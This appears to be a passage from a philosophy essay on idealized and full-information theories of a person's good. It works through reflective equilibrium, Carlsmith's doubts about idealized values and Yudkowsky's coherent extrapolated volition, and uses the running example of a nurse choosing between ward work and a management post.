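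But the need for agreement is not evidence that people would agree. Someone who doubts that full rationality would change the sister's mind can accept everything Smith says about disapproval and conclude that people are less entitled to disapprove than they think. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) rejects his earlier answer to what makes basic desires open to criticism and looks for a better one in what it is to be an agent.

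### Knowing more than one life

To advise the nurse well, S+ would have to know what life on the ward and life in management would each be like for her. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable, largely because he doubts that one mind could know many lives from the inside and then compare them.

Sobel thinks some experiences reveal things nobody can learn in any other way, a point philosophers now discuss under the heading of transformative experience. If so, even very good descriptions of the lives would not be enough, and S+ has to live them herself. *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument, distinguishes two ways she might do it.

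She could live them one after another and remember them all. But once she remembers thirty years in management, she cannot find out what it is like to spend a career on the ward without ever having managed anyone. Sobel makes this point about Amish people, many of whom have little experience of how other people live. Someone who remembered many other lives could not learn what their lives are like for them, because their unfamiliarity with the alternatives is part of that experience.

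Or she could forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But each life brings its own standards. As a ward nurse she thought meetings were a way of avoiding patients, and as a manager she thought sitting with one patient was a poor use of her training. When both memories return, S+ has two conflicting judgments and needs some standpoint from which to decide between them.

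Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, similarly doubts that an "Ideal Advisor" is a coherent idea. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article, explains the doubt by comparing two choices. Choosing peach ice cream over licorice does not give a person new tastes. But someone choosing between becoming attentive to other people's feelings and staying stubbornly blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. She would normally have to be a certain sort of person already to appreciate either life fully. An advisor who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin thinks this raises difficult problems for the account but does not prove that such an advisor is impossible.

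One reply is that S+ is imaginary, so her powers can be as great as the theory needs. *Against utilitarianism* objects that Sobel treats an ideal being as if it had human weaknesses, for instance when he suggests that the choices might drive S+ mad, or that she might find the actual person so pathetic that she wished her dead. But Sobel also has an argument that does not depend on S+ having such weaknesses. In a passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, he says that the limitations the theory removes help shape how people value things. The nurse treasures her one free evening a week because she gets tired and her time is limited. It is unclear how much someone who had lived a thousand lives and never got tired would value a free evening.

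A better and more modest reply is that the theory can be limited to comparing a few options and giving a rough answer. *Against utilitarianism* reports that Stephen Campbell defended something like this in a 2006 master's thesis. The advisor in his theory compares lives in pairs, and Campbell thinks the ranking need only be accurate, not perfectly precise. He points out that people manage to compare ice creams without great precision. Railton also observes that people often know how a small change in belief would affect a desire. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to his stomach, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A series of such changes might turn Lonnie into Lonnie-Plus if the order in which he learns things makes no difference in the end, but Railton calls that a big "if".

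This reply gives up the idea that every person has one best possible life. S+ might be able to tell that the nurse would be happier on her present ward than in this particular post, but have no idea whether she should have been a cellist. Railton allows that several lives could be equally good for someone. But S+ may also be unable to rank some pairs of lives even as equal, and the theory then implies that neither life is better for the nurse.

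*Against utilitarianism* also proposes letting S+ make mistakes, arguing that no moral theory could guide people if it required an infallible judge. This seems fair if S+ is only a way of finding out what is good for the nurse. But if S+'s wanting something makes it good for the nurse, there is no independent fact for S+ to be mistaken about. Railton's view handles this problem somewhat better, because he thinks facts about the actual person make a thing good for her. He hopes that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs might one day make the imaginary person unnecessary, but nobody has such a theory yet.

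### Why the nurse should listen

Even if S+ exists and has made up her mind, Rosati asks why the actual person should care what S+ has decided. In her view, what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. Loeb calls this thought one of the main attractions of accounts like these. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), Loeb asks why anyone should take an interest in her own good if it need not be connected to her motivations.

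Rosati objects that full information may break the connection between a person and the advice of her fully informed self, S+. Suppose a woman freely tells her friends about their faults. To grasp how this feels to them, S+ has to empathize with them. The woman has little empathy, so S+ acquires emotions that she lacks, and may come to want her to keep quiet about their faults. But the woman can hear this advice and be unmoved by it. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and sees no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of herself wants her to.

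The comparison is unfair to Railton. His advisor would know that the woman hates chocolate and would advise her to order something else. The case of the woman with the unhappy friends is harder, because S+ has to decide how much her friends' discomfort should matter to someone who hardly notices it. Railton admits that S+ may find it psychologically impossible to set her own desires aside while imagining herself in the other person's place. He treats this as a measurement problem, like a survey question that changes the preference it is meant to measure. Rosati's worry is more basic, that the actual person might have no reason to heed even a perfectly measured want.

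Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that the changes involved in becoming fully informed are beneficial. He also argues that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the woman already wishes she were kinder, S+'s sympathy is something she wanted for herself, and S+'s advice naturally has authority for her. This is a good reply for people who have such ideals, but if the woman is proud of her bluntness, Beaulieu would need another way to show that acquiring sympathy benefits her. He cannot simply say that S+ is glad to have it, because Rosati questions S+'s authority.

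Norlin suggests a more promising change, giving S+ only as much information as the actual person can take in. He thinks Rosati might accept this, because she is willing to consult a person under what she calls ordinary optimal conditions, when that person is calm and aware of the information available to them. The blunt woman could still learn that two friends have stopped ringing her and that both mentioned her remarks. But she could not learn what it would be like to have a closer friendship that depended on sympathy she doesn't have. Under the revised theory, missing such a friendship cannot count as a loss to her, although people who know her might think it the greatest loss in her life.

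Railton would answer Rosati that people generally do care. If someone became vividly convinced that her desire would not survive full reflection on the facts, she would feel that this counted against acting on it. He grants that this may be a fact about human psychology rather than a requirement of reason. So a nurse who did not care about S+'s opinion would be unusual, but not necessarily irrational.

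Most people would probably listen to their fully rational selves if they could. But *Good advice and rational action* (2000) points out that nobody has access to what her fully rational self would advise, and that people take advice only from other people. The nurse can talk to a former colleague who went into management. The colleague knows what the job is like, but her advice has to serve as evidence of what S+ would want, and she may only be describing what suited her.

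### Whether information improves a desire

Full-information theories combine the idea that a person's good depends on her own motives with the idea that she judges better when she knows more. Loeb questions whether the second idea supports these theories, since gaining information may change a person's motives without improving them.

Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) illustrates the difficulty with an honest civil servant who might start taking bribes if he dwelt vividly on everything he could do with the money. Dwelling on it would expose him to a temptation he had sensibly avoided, without teaching him that honesty was overrated.

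Loeb also objects to Brandt's limit on which information counts. If only the science of her own day counts, what is good for a person depends implausibly on when she lives. A doctor in 1920 who loved cigarettes might have gone through all of Brandt's therapy and kept her desire to smoke, even though smoking was bad for her. Removing the limit brings back the problem of S+'s powers, because a person might need many lifetimes to learn everything relevant. Loeb doubts that human psychology would allow so much learning. *Against utilitarianism* replies that a being with a different psychology is still physically possible. That may be true, but it does little to show that the being's preferences would tell us what is good for a human.

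Sobel's later work suggests a better defence. In 2009 he argued that the purpose of the information is to give a person a more accurate idea of what an option would be like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might have her clear her palate between flavours and change the order in which she tries them, so that she responds to the ice cream and not to the toothpaste she used beforehand. On this view, a change of desire is an improvement when the person now wants, or rejects, the option as it really is. If the nurse loses interest in the post on learning that its holder has no say over night staffing, the change is an improvement because she had wanted the post as she wrongly imagined it.

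The defence works less well for the civil servant. He now knows what the bribes would buy, and he wants them more than ever. Railton could say that the money might be good for him even though it would be wrong to take it. This is consistent, but it means that a person can rightly despise his own informed desire. Lewis's question, whether he wants to want the money, is a better guide to his values. But if dwelling on the money had corrupted that attitude too, more information would still have made things worse.

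Velleman objects that the same facts can affect a person differently depending on how she represents them. A complete list of facts does not determine whether she should think of them as numbers, as pictures or as a story about somebody. Brandt asks her to represent the facts vividly, but she can do that in many ways.

Suppose this hospital does let its managers decide how many nurses work at night. If the nurse takes the management post, she will add a second nurse to the night shift on her old ward, which will prevent six falls a year. If she stays at the bedside, she will sit with about three hundred frightened patients a year who would otherwise be alone. S+ knows all this and who the patients are, and she has to decide which job she wants the nurse to take.

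If S+ thinks about the choice in numbers, she may favour the post, because a fall can break a hip and an hour of fear passes. If she pictures a man gripping his bed rail at three in the morning, she may want the nurse to stay, but picturing an old woman lying on a bathroom floor could change her mind. Brandt tells her to go over the facts repeatedly, but he does not say how to divide them up. If she pictures every patient once, she will imagine three hundred frightened people and only six falls, but if she pictures one typical patient of each kind, she will give fear and falls equal attention. Her advice could differ between these two cases even though she has made no factual error in either.

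A defender of full information could have S+ try every accurate way of representing the facts, and count only the wants that S+ keeps under all of them. This would probably rule out the nurse's wish to outrank a colleague she dislikes, since the wish would look petty however S+ pictured it. But S+'s preference between the two jobs might change from one representation to another, and the theory would then imply that neither job is better for the nurse.

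Alternatively, S+ could choose the most suitable representation. Figures are useful for comparing how many people a decision affects, while a scene better conveys what it is like to be afraid and alone. S+ could reasonably use both and decide how much attention each deserves. But she would then be judging how much numbers should matter compared with one person's fear, so the process would no longer be value-free in the way Brandt intended. This judgement is also a large part of what the nurse was unsure about when she filled in the survey.

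## Which process of reflection counts

S+ has to decide how much one person's fear should matter compared with a set of figures before she can advise the nurse. Her answer depends on the procedure she uses to get from facts and feelings to a conclusion, and more facts won't settle it. She could use many procedures, and her choice would hardly matter if they all led to the same conclusion.

### Reflective equilibrium

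Moral philosophers most often use a procedure called reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls named in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person who follows it adjusts her judgements about cases and her general principles until they fit each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, philosophers who argue for a principle with examples are probably using the method, whether or not they mention it.

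*What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, gives a five-step recipe. The nurse could follow it like this.

1. She starts with her moral judgements, which can be particular or general. She thinks she was right to sit with a frightened man last week. She also thinks that patients do not matter more because they happen to be in front of her.
2. She filters them. She drops judgements that she made without knowing the facts, while upset or with little confidence, those that keep changing, and those where she stood to gain or lose by the answer.
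3. She proposes a principle that would explain the judgements that remain, such as "I should work where I prevent the most harm."
4. She looks for conflicts and revises something whenever she finds one. Her principle implies that she wasted an hour with a dying man whom nobody could help. She can amend the principle, or accept that she wasted the hour.
5. She repeats the fourth step until nothing conflicts.

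Filtering out judgements from people who stand to gain or lose makes sense for a juror, but the nurse is thinking about her own job, so she stands to gain or lose whatever she concludes. If she applied this filter strictly, she would have almost no judgements about the post left. Excluding judgements that people make while upset is also questionable, because an outraged person may recognize a serious wrong more reliably than a calm person. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* sensibly suggests treating the reasons for filtering as beliefs open to revision like any others. The nurse could then keep her unease about leaving the ward and decide later how far to trust it.

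A person who considers only principles that roughly match her existing judgements reaches what Rawls called narrow reflective equilibrium, and ends up with a tidier version of what she already thought. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which she also considers rival principles and the arguments for them. Ideally she would consider all of them, though he doubted that anyone could.

In 1979, Norman Daniels described wide reflective equilibrium as a fit between three sets of beliefs: considered judgements, principles and background theories. The nurse's background theories might include a view about whether one person's suffering can outweigh another's, and some psychology about how exhaustion affects kindness. She may revise any belief in these sets, so she could end up with very different values.

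Daniels added that background theories need some support of their own. Suppose the nurse defends her wish to stay on the ward by appealing to the theory that patients recover faster when they know their nurse. The theory gives her a further reason to stay if she learned it from hospital records, but not if she believes it only because leaving feels like desertion.

A person can stop reflecting when her judgements, principles and theories fit together. In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reflective Equilibrium*, Daniels described the aim as the highest degree of acceptability or credibility "for us". The stopping point is provisional, since a new case or argument could reopen any question. It also isn't enough that she has noticed no conflicts, because she may not have looked for them.

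### What the procedure leaves open

The fourth step requires the nurse to revise either a principle or a judgement, but it doesn't specify which. According to another encyclopedia's article, also titled *Reflective Equilibrium*, she should decide each time by asking what seems most likely to be correct. But what seems correct to her depends partly on how much she trusts principles compared with her reactions to cases.

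Suppose she has ten considered judgements about her work. The principle that she should work where she prevents the most harm fits seven of them. A longer principle fits all ten, but it has two exceptions, one for patients who already rely on her and one for patients whom nobody can cure. The simpler principle avoids both exceptions but requires her to revise three judgements. She will keep the longer principle if she would give up only one judgement to remove each exception, and choose the simpler one if she would give up two for each.

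With the longer principle she would probably stay on the ward, and with the simpler one she might take the post to put a second nurse on the night shift. Her principles and judgements would agree either way. Reflective equilibrium has no rule for weighing simplicity against fit, so it cannot show that either choice was a mistake.

Rawls acknowledged that even one person might have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of her reflection might affect the principles she settled on, but he set these questions aside. One complaint about reflective equilibrium is that it fails to determine which principles to choose. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, which defends the method, replies that this complaint assumes there is some way to choose that doesn't rely on anyone's judgement. T. M. Scanlon, another defender, grants that the method allows almost any kind of argument. But he denies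 that this makes it empty, because a person using it may not treat any class of judgements as settled, or as worthless, before she begins.

These replies are good if the nurse wants a sensible way to think, but less helpful if "what she would endorse on reflection" is supposed to mean a single answer, because she could follow the method without error and reach either of two answers.

### The watch with a flat battery

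Someone who believes in independent facts about value should simply choose the procedure of reflection most likely to discover them. David Enoch, in "Why Idealize?" (2005), compares this to telling the time. A person who wants to know the time has good reason to make sure her watch has a charged battery, because the time doesn't depend on what her watch shows. But if the time were whatever her watch showed, a flat battery could not make the watch wrong, and she would have no such reason to charge it.

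Enoch uses the comparison to argue against philosophers who think people's responses make things valuable. These philosophers usually appeal to the responses of someone calmer and better informed than the actual person. But if that person's responses determine what is valuable, there seems to be nothing for a better-placed person to get right. These philosophers therefore need another reason for idealization, which means replacing the actual person with the imagined one.

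Defenders of idealizing could say that it gives more plausible results. If people's actual desires determined what was good for them, milk would be good for Railton's dehydrated traveller because he craves it. Enoch replies that a theory needs other support, or its defenders are just adjusting it to give the answers they already wanted. Defenders could also point out that people usually try to imagine an option fully before they decide whether it would be good for them. Enoch thinks people do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an independent fact to discover. He concedes that his argument is much weaker against philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value.

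Sobel's defence of full information, with its comparison to tasting ice cream, was a reply to Enoch. He thinks idealization does track independent facts, but facts about what the options are like, not about their value. He also finds it odd to suspect theorists of using full information to get the answers they want, since critics complain that nobody could know what a fully informed person would want.

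Enoch thinks philosophers who want a person's good to connect with her own motives should start from the desires she actually has. Sobel answers that this would include desires she feels alienated from, and that her informed desires often feel more like her own. For example, a visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't feel alienated from the desire he then forms to go to a particular restaurant.

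Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. But Sobel does seem to have explained why someone who denies independent facts about value should still care about accurate information. His explanation doesn't cover everything philosophers require of the imagined person. They often require her to be calm, for example, and it isn't obvious that calm people always see a hospital ward more accurately than frightened people do. An accurate picture of both jobs also wouldn't tell the nurse how to resolve a conflict between them.

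### Insight or corruption

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines what else might justify a procedure in his essay "On the limits of idealized values" (2021). He had been inclined to accept that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, she would favour it after some process of idealization. He explains why he came to doubt that this could give anyone an authoritative standard.

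Carlsmith contrasts people with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to make paperclips. Its programmers wrote this goal in one place, so they could make the robot much more intelligent and check that the goal hadn't changed. But people's values are mixed up with their beliefs, habits and conflicting feelings, and idealization has to turn this mixture into a coherent set of values. We therefore can't choose a procedure by requiring it to preserve the person's true values, because on this theory the procedure determines what those values are.

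Carlsmith then considers how much a person would have to change to have full information. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This being shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces in complicated patterns between tiny mirrored machines. It can't explain why this world is good. It says the world is a bit like happiness, mentions abstract jazz, and thinks the short answer to whether any of it is conscious is probably no. He could instead create a world of happy puppies, which he at least understands, but the being says this would be a dreadful mistake.

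The theory implies that if the right procedure produced this being, then the being is right about what is valuable for Carlsmith. But he can't tell whether it has seen something precious that he can't see, or has become something alien that he has no reason to defer to. Knowing that he would agree with it after the same changes doesn't help, because he would agree in either case.

In another of his examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel tends to turn its readers into egoists, and that it would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. He now considers it brainwashing, but after reading it he would think it had shown him a better way to live. He can't use his values to decide whether his idealized self reads the novel, because those values depend on the decision.

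The nurse might face a milder version of this. Suppose the hospital sends new managers on a course, and nearly everyone comes back talking about patients as occupied beds. She knows that if she went, she would do the same and consider it a more mature way to think.

We might distinguish insight from corruption by asking whether an influence would have worked whatever its content. A hypnotist could have given the nurse any ambition at all, which seems a reason to distrust the one she got. But people also tend to become attached to whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that corruption. The test could also approve the novel, since it might convert readers because of what it contains, even if the altruist is right to avoid it.

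### Three ways to choose a procedure

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure: by facts that do not depend on the person, by her actual attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have if idealized.

Full information is Carlsmith's best candidate for a procedure that does not depend on the person's attitudes. He is attracted to the idea that, if there are no independent facts about value, someone who knows everything has learned all she can from the world, and the rest is up to her. But philosophers who follow Hume hold that facts alone cannot settle what a person should want for its own sake, so on their view even full information would leave that question open.

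A procedure therefore has to include more than information. It might require sympathy, a calm mood or a particular balance between principles and judgements, and each of these needs a justification. Carlsmith questions the suggestion that we copy the balance that works in science, and prefer simple principles in ethics because simple theories tend to be true in physics. Carlsmith's reason is that we prefer simple theories in physics because they are more accurate, whereas on this view ethics has no independent truth for a principle to match.

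If the facts do not determine which procedure to use, the nurse could use the one she favours. But she may be as divided about procedures as she is about the jobs. Some days she trusts long talks with friends, and on others she thinks they only confuse her. She would then have no settled preference to help her choose a procedure, just as a committee that disagrees about voting rules has no agreed way to vote on them.

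Carlsmith doubts that a person's attitudes about procedures should have authority over all her other attitudes, even if she has a settled preference among procedures. Watson raised a similar doubt about second-order desires. Also, if her actual attitudes determined which procedure to use, she could never be wrong about that choice. Suppose she wants her values to be perfectly consistent, then discovers that consistency would require her to stop caring about people she can't cure. She could reasonably keep caring about them and conclude that she had put too much faith in consistency.

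The remaining option is the procedure she would favour if she were idealized, but we would first need to know how to idealize her. We could look for a procedure that a person would approve of after going through it, but Carlsmith concludes that this sort of approval is too easy to get. The altruist would approve of reading the novel once it had made him an egoist, and a skilful brainwasher could make his victims grateful.

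Adding independent checks does not solve the problem. The nurse might accept whatever ten copies of her would decide after a thousand years of thought, with ten more copies checking every step. But she could have used a hundred copies, or given them more time, and each set of checkers might need checking too. Unlike Frankfurt's man checking a sum, she can't be confident of an answer that is independent of the procedure, because on this view the procedure determines the answer.

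These difficulties would matter less if different procedures led to similar values. Carlsmith thinks they might, and that some disagreement would be tolerable. None of his remotely plausible idealized selves wants to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible, so he can say that devoting his life to either would be a mistake. Similarly, the nurse might find that plausible versions of her disagree about whether to take the post, but that none would take it to humiliate a colleague.

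### Choosing whom to trust

Carlsmith concludes that these imagined selves are better thought of as advisers than as authorities. A person can consult as many as she likes, but she has to choose how far to trust each one, and in choosing she partly creates the self whose values she will live by. One of Carlsmith's friends was upset by the thought that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend could reject that self. Even if he would become Voldemort under conditions he had considered ideal, he would still have to decide what to do about that fact.

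Carlsmith says this brings his view closer to existentialism than people who talk about idealized values usually admit. It also gives him a problem like Sartre's. If the nurse's choice doesn't have to match any standard, it may seem no better than tossing a coin. Carlsmith admits he has no complete answer, but notes that someone who makes such a choice is not indifferent between the options. That is true, but it shows only that she cares about the result, not that she has a reason for her choice.

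A reader who commented on the essay also objected that a person can't choose her advisers from a neutral position. The nurse's eleven years on one ward will influence whom she trusts. If she had spent them in an office, she might have trusted different people and felt just as free in choosing them.

Even so, Carlsmith describes the nurse's position better than the theory he criticises does. She has to give the hospital an answer, and no imagined version of her can make that decision for her. But his view makes things harder for an interviewer who wants to discover her values, because if reflection partly creates them, a complete set may not exist before she reflects.

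### Colleagues first or managers first

Reflection is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order in which someone encounters information, arguments or experiences. Carlsmith thinks this could happen even to someone who eventually learned everything. The example of the nurse illustrates how it might happen within two weeks.

Suppose she takes two weeks off to think about the post, and spends one week talking to her colleagues on the ward and the other talking to managers. If she sees her colleagues first, one of them tells her about a man who stopped shouting when somebody held his hand. She decides that nursing is mainly about being with patients. The following week, a manager explains that a second nurse on the night shift would prevent six falls a year. She believes him, but thinks people talk this way once they have stopped seeing patients.

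If she sees the managers first, she hears about the falls before she has settled on any principle. She imagines the six people on the floor and decides that a good nurse must care about patients she will never meet. A week later, her colleague's story moves her, but she thinks the man got attention because he was the one making noise. She now wants to take the post.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose she gives a consideration a weight of 8 when she hears it alone, but halves the weight of anything that conflicts with a principle she has already adopted. If she sees her colleagues first, comfort at the bedside gets 8 and preventing falls gets 4. If she sees the managers first, the weights are reversed. She has the same temperament and hears the same facts in both cases.

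Some of the halving is legitimate, because reflective equilibrium allows people to revise their judgements to fit a principle they find convincing. If adopting a principle never changed how the nurse weighed later considerations, adopting it would make very little difference. But the method does not determine how much influence the principle should have, and some of the halving may be a bias. Psychologists have measured order effects in people's moral judgements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that someone who knew about them could compensate. The nurse could, for instance, hear everyone again in the opposite order, but she would already have a principle by then, so the second round would not repeat the first in reverse.

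Scanlon suggests that people who reach different equilibria should look for the point where they diverged and ask whether one of them made a worse decision there. The two versions of the nurse might discover that one of them had misunderstood how often patients fall. If they found no mistake and no reason to prefer either route, Scanlon would say that both views were equally justified. The nurse may be content with this, since both jobs are worthwhile. But a researcher who wanted to record the ranking the nurse would endorse on reflection would have two to choose from, and they would differ because of whom the nurse happened to see first.

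### Coherent extrapolated volition

Groups face similar problems. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, proposed that an AI powerful enough to reshape the world should be guided by what he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. He wanted to keep its programmers from imposing their values on everyone else, and to avoid giving people a reason to fight over who controlled it.

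"Volition" here means roughly what someone would choose if she were not making mistakes. In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a person wants a diamond and picks box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. In one sense she wants box B. Extrapolating people's volition means working out what they would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He also imagines that they have grown up further together, with the chance to influence each other as they did.

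The proposal combines different ways of choosing a procedure. Someone could recommend knowing more and thinking faster to anybody, but becoming more like the person one wishes to be depends on one's actual attitudes. Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should follow people's wishes about how to extrapolate. If this means their present wishes, people could be mistaken about the procedure, and if it means their extrapolated wishes, the definition risks being circular.

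"Coherent" means that the AI would act on people's extrapolated wishes only where those wishes agreed strongly enough. Yudkowsky wanted disagreement to stop the AI more easily than agreement could make it act. He also distinguished three ways extrapolation could go badly for an individual. "Spread" means that her future wishes are unpredictable, for example because they depend on whom she meets first. "Muddle" means that her wishes contradict each other. "Distance" measures how far her extrapolated wishes are from anything her present self could accept or understand, so Carlsmith's galaxy-sized self would be very distant.

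If we applied the proposal to everyone who works in the nurse's hospital, their extrapolated wishes would probably all include that no patient should lie on the floor for an hour after a fall. They might differ on whether to spend money on managers who prevent falls or on nurses who sit with frightened people. The condition would then prevent the AI from acting on the question that troubles the nurse. Yudkowsky would count this as an advantage, since it leaves people to settle the matter for themselves. But it means the proposal works best where reflection has already removed the disagreement.

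Agreement may also be a poor sign of insight. If everyone in the hospital read the novel and became an egoist, they would agree that egoism was wiser. People who grow up together can also pass their mistakes to each other. Agreement among people who reached the same conclusion separately would be better evidence, but only if there were an independent fact to discover. Someone who denies such facts could still defend the convergence condition as a fair rule for deciding when to act on behalf of a whole group. That seems the best reason for having it, and it doesn't require the agreed values to be correct.

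### Small steps

Another reader who commented on Carlsmith's essay agreed that idealization does not work as a definition of what is good, but thought it could still be useful if people took small steps and each stage approved the next. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable version to defer to.

The nurse could start by catching up on sleep after her night shifts. Once rested, she might decide to find out who controls night staffing, and then ask to shadow a manager for two weeks. At each stage she would understand what she was about to do and why it might help. If something seemed to be going wrong, she could stop. She would not have that chance if someone turned her into a being with complete information in one afternoon.

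Carlsmith has a similar reaction to an imaginary ghost of himself that can travel anywhere in space and time and has unlimited patience. He trusts it a good deal, partly because it isn't much cleverer than he is and he can imagine what it would be like. When he lets it build a civilization of other ghosts and modify itself, he trusts the results at first but gradually loses confidence as they become harder to understand.

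Small steps also suit people who already have firm convictions. One argument for everyone to bet that different procedures will converge is that no outcome is better than any other if they don't. A third reader objected that this holds only for people whose values are still vague. Someone who is sure that she should not abandon her patients could lose something she cares about if she deferred to a procedure she barely understood. She could instead use cautious procedures to work out what she is unsure of, such as how many hours a week she needs to spend on the ward.

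But the nurse could approve of every step and still not approve of the overall change. Suppose the altruist reads the novel one chapter at a time. The first chapter makes him slightly more selfish, and he is happy to read the second. By the end he is an egoist, and he has agreed to every chapter. But he approved only the first chapter by his original standards, because the novel had already begun to change them by the time he approved the others.

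The order of the steps also matters. The nurse might equally approve of seeing her colleagues first or the managers first, and either choice would lead to further choices that seemed reasonable when she made them. The reader who proposed small steps accepted that even simple ones involve value judgements, since they can change the balance between a person's conflicting desires. They also expected the approach to become much less useful after the most obvious problems had been fixed. A rested, well-informed nurse will still have to decide which further changes would be improvements.

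She could require, as a safeguard, that her present self would approve of the final result if someone explained it to her. This would protect the altruist from the novel. But if two years in management would teach the nurse to value something she cannot appreciate now, the safeguard would prevent her from learning it.

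## When a change of values is an improvement

Suppose the nurse takes the post, and after two years in management she cares more about preventing falls than about sitting with frightened patients. There may be no single answer to whether S+ would share her new ranking. But she has held both views, so she can compare them and ask the smaller question of whether moving from the earlier one to the later one was a gain.

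Charles Taylor defends this way of arguing about values in *Explanation and Practical Reason* (1989). He thinks people give up on moral argument too early because they ask for "criteria", considerations that both sides must accept and that are enough to show which side is right. In a deep dispute, no consideration meets both conditions. Taylor would start instead from what a person already accepts and try to show her that her present view depends on a confusion or on something she has avoided looking at.

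### Correcting an error

Some of Taylor's examples come from private life. Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne, because he also resents her and has vaguely assumed that nobody can love and resent the same person. Once he sees that people can do both, he is certain that he loves her. Pete, an eldest son, screams at his parents and bullies the younger children because he feels cheated. He half-consciously believes that the eldest deserves more. When he becomes fully aware of this belief, he can't accept it, and he starts to behave better. Joe and Pete trust their new views because they know they reached them by clearing up a confusion, not because they measured the old and new views against a separate standard.

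The nurse might have a similar story about professional distance. In training she decided that a good nurse doesn't grow fond of patients, because she assumed fondness would make her panic in an emergency. Over the years, several patients she was fond of went into cardiac arrest, and her hands were steady every time. She now values closeness as well as composure. Her younger self could have recognized the mistake, since her only objection to fondness was that it would make her panic. Changing back would not correct a mistake, because she would have to forget those emergencies or start believing again that fondness leads to panic.

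Taylor's test relies on an asymmetry between a change of values and its reverse. A change is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission that someone with the earlier view could recognize, and the reverse change would not correct one.

He finds the same pattern in the history of science. Followers of Aristotle believed that nothing moves unless something is moving it, so they struggled to explain why a cannonball keeps going after it leaves the cannon. They knew this was a problem and searched in vain for whatever was pushing the ball. Later physicists held that continued motion needs no explanation, which solved the problem and showed why the Aristotelians had run into it. Nobody could tell an equally plausible story about a move from the later physics back to Aristotle's.

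But people with the earlier view may not have noticed any problem. In eighteenth-century France, crowds watched executioners torture a man to death for parricide. Taylor doesn't think these people considered pain irrelevant. They believed that a terrible crime disturbed the order of the universe and that only a terrible punishment could restore it. When people stopped believing in such an order, they no longer had a reason to let restoring it outweigh the pain. Taylor allows that other causes contributed to the change, some of them perhaps sinister. But the example shows how a person could come to rank her values differently by giving up a false belief about the world.

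The nurse could do this if she grew up believing that mothers should not run departments. Such a belief usually comes with a supporting claim, such as that mothers are too distracted to manage a budget. Taylor points out that people can refute claims about unequal ability by testing them in practice. If a mother of three runs a neighboring ward well, the nurse has a reason to change her mind, and it is one her earlier self would have understood.

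Taylor concludes from such an argument only that the later view is better than the earlier one, or "less false". Some further view may turn out to be better still. The nurse can therefore know that she was right to stop avoiding fondness, even if she doesn't know what she would value after a thousand years of thought. Participants make the same kind of comparison when they judge one value wiser than another for a moral graph.

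But a series of improvements need not lead everyone to the same values. Someone walking uphill in fog can be sure that every step takes her higher and still finish on the lower of two summits. Taylor also admits that some differences may be too great for any argument to resolve. People today have almost no understanding of what human sacrifice meant to the Aztecs, so it is hard to say what an Aztec priest could have recognized as an error.

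### Honesty and tact

People often change which of two good values they put first, without having been wrong to hold either. As a student, one nurse put honesty before tact. When a patient asked only for a glass of water, she told him how badly his operation had gone, and he cried for an hour. After that she put tact first and soothed everybody, until another patient turned down treatment he needed because she had let him think he was recovering.

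In *All Things Considered* (2004), Ruth Chang asks how anyone can judge that one option is better overall when each is better in some respect. When a philosophy department chooses between an original candidate and a clear one, its members rely on a more comprehensive value, philosophical talent. Originality and clarity are parts of this value, and it determines how much each of them matters. She proposes that something similar happens even when the considerations are very different, such as cost, taste and healthiness when someone orders lunch.

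Honesty and tact could both be parts of taking a patient seriously. If a man asks whether his tumour has come back and has to decide about more treatment, taking him seriously requires a true answer. Tact then affects only how the nurse gives it, perhaps sitting down, with his wife in the room. If he asks, ten minutes before his daughter visits, whether his scar looks dreadful, he has nothing to decide, and the nurse can let tact come first. She can truthfully tell him that it is healing well.

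Chang was explaining single judgements, not changes of values, but her idea fits well with Taylor's test. When the nurse stops putting the same value first in every case and asks what taking each patient seriously requires, she can explain why honesty was right about the tumour and wrong with the man who wanted water. With her old rule she couldn't explain the second case, although she knew at the time that something had gone wrong.

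Chang argues that honesty and tact need a third value to determine which takes priority, even though two physical forces combine without a third. She says every force acts all the time, whereas people first have to determine which values matter in a situation. Beauty, for example, matters when a designer chooses a model, but not when a department appoints a philosopher. She also doubts that a principle could settle the priority if it merely listed which value comes first in each case. Two nurses who accepted such a list could not disagree about how much honesty should count in a particular case, but people who share a principle do disagree about such things.

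Chang thinks many comprehensive values have no name. She imagines two secretaries in 1950 who agree that demanding sexual favours from an employee who wants to keep her job is worse than treating such behaviour as a joke. They compare exploitation, disrespect and condescension competently without having the term "sexual harassment". Allowing nameless values makes Chang's proposal more plausible but also easier to abuse, since the nurse could justify any ranking by appealing to a nameless value that happens to support it. Chang's safeguard is that people can be wrong about a real value. If someone gives one part of it nearly all the weight, we can say that he has misjudged the value, not merely that he has chosen different weights.

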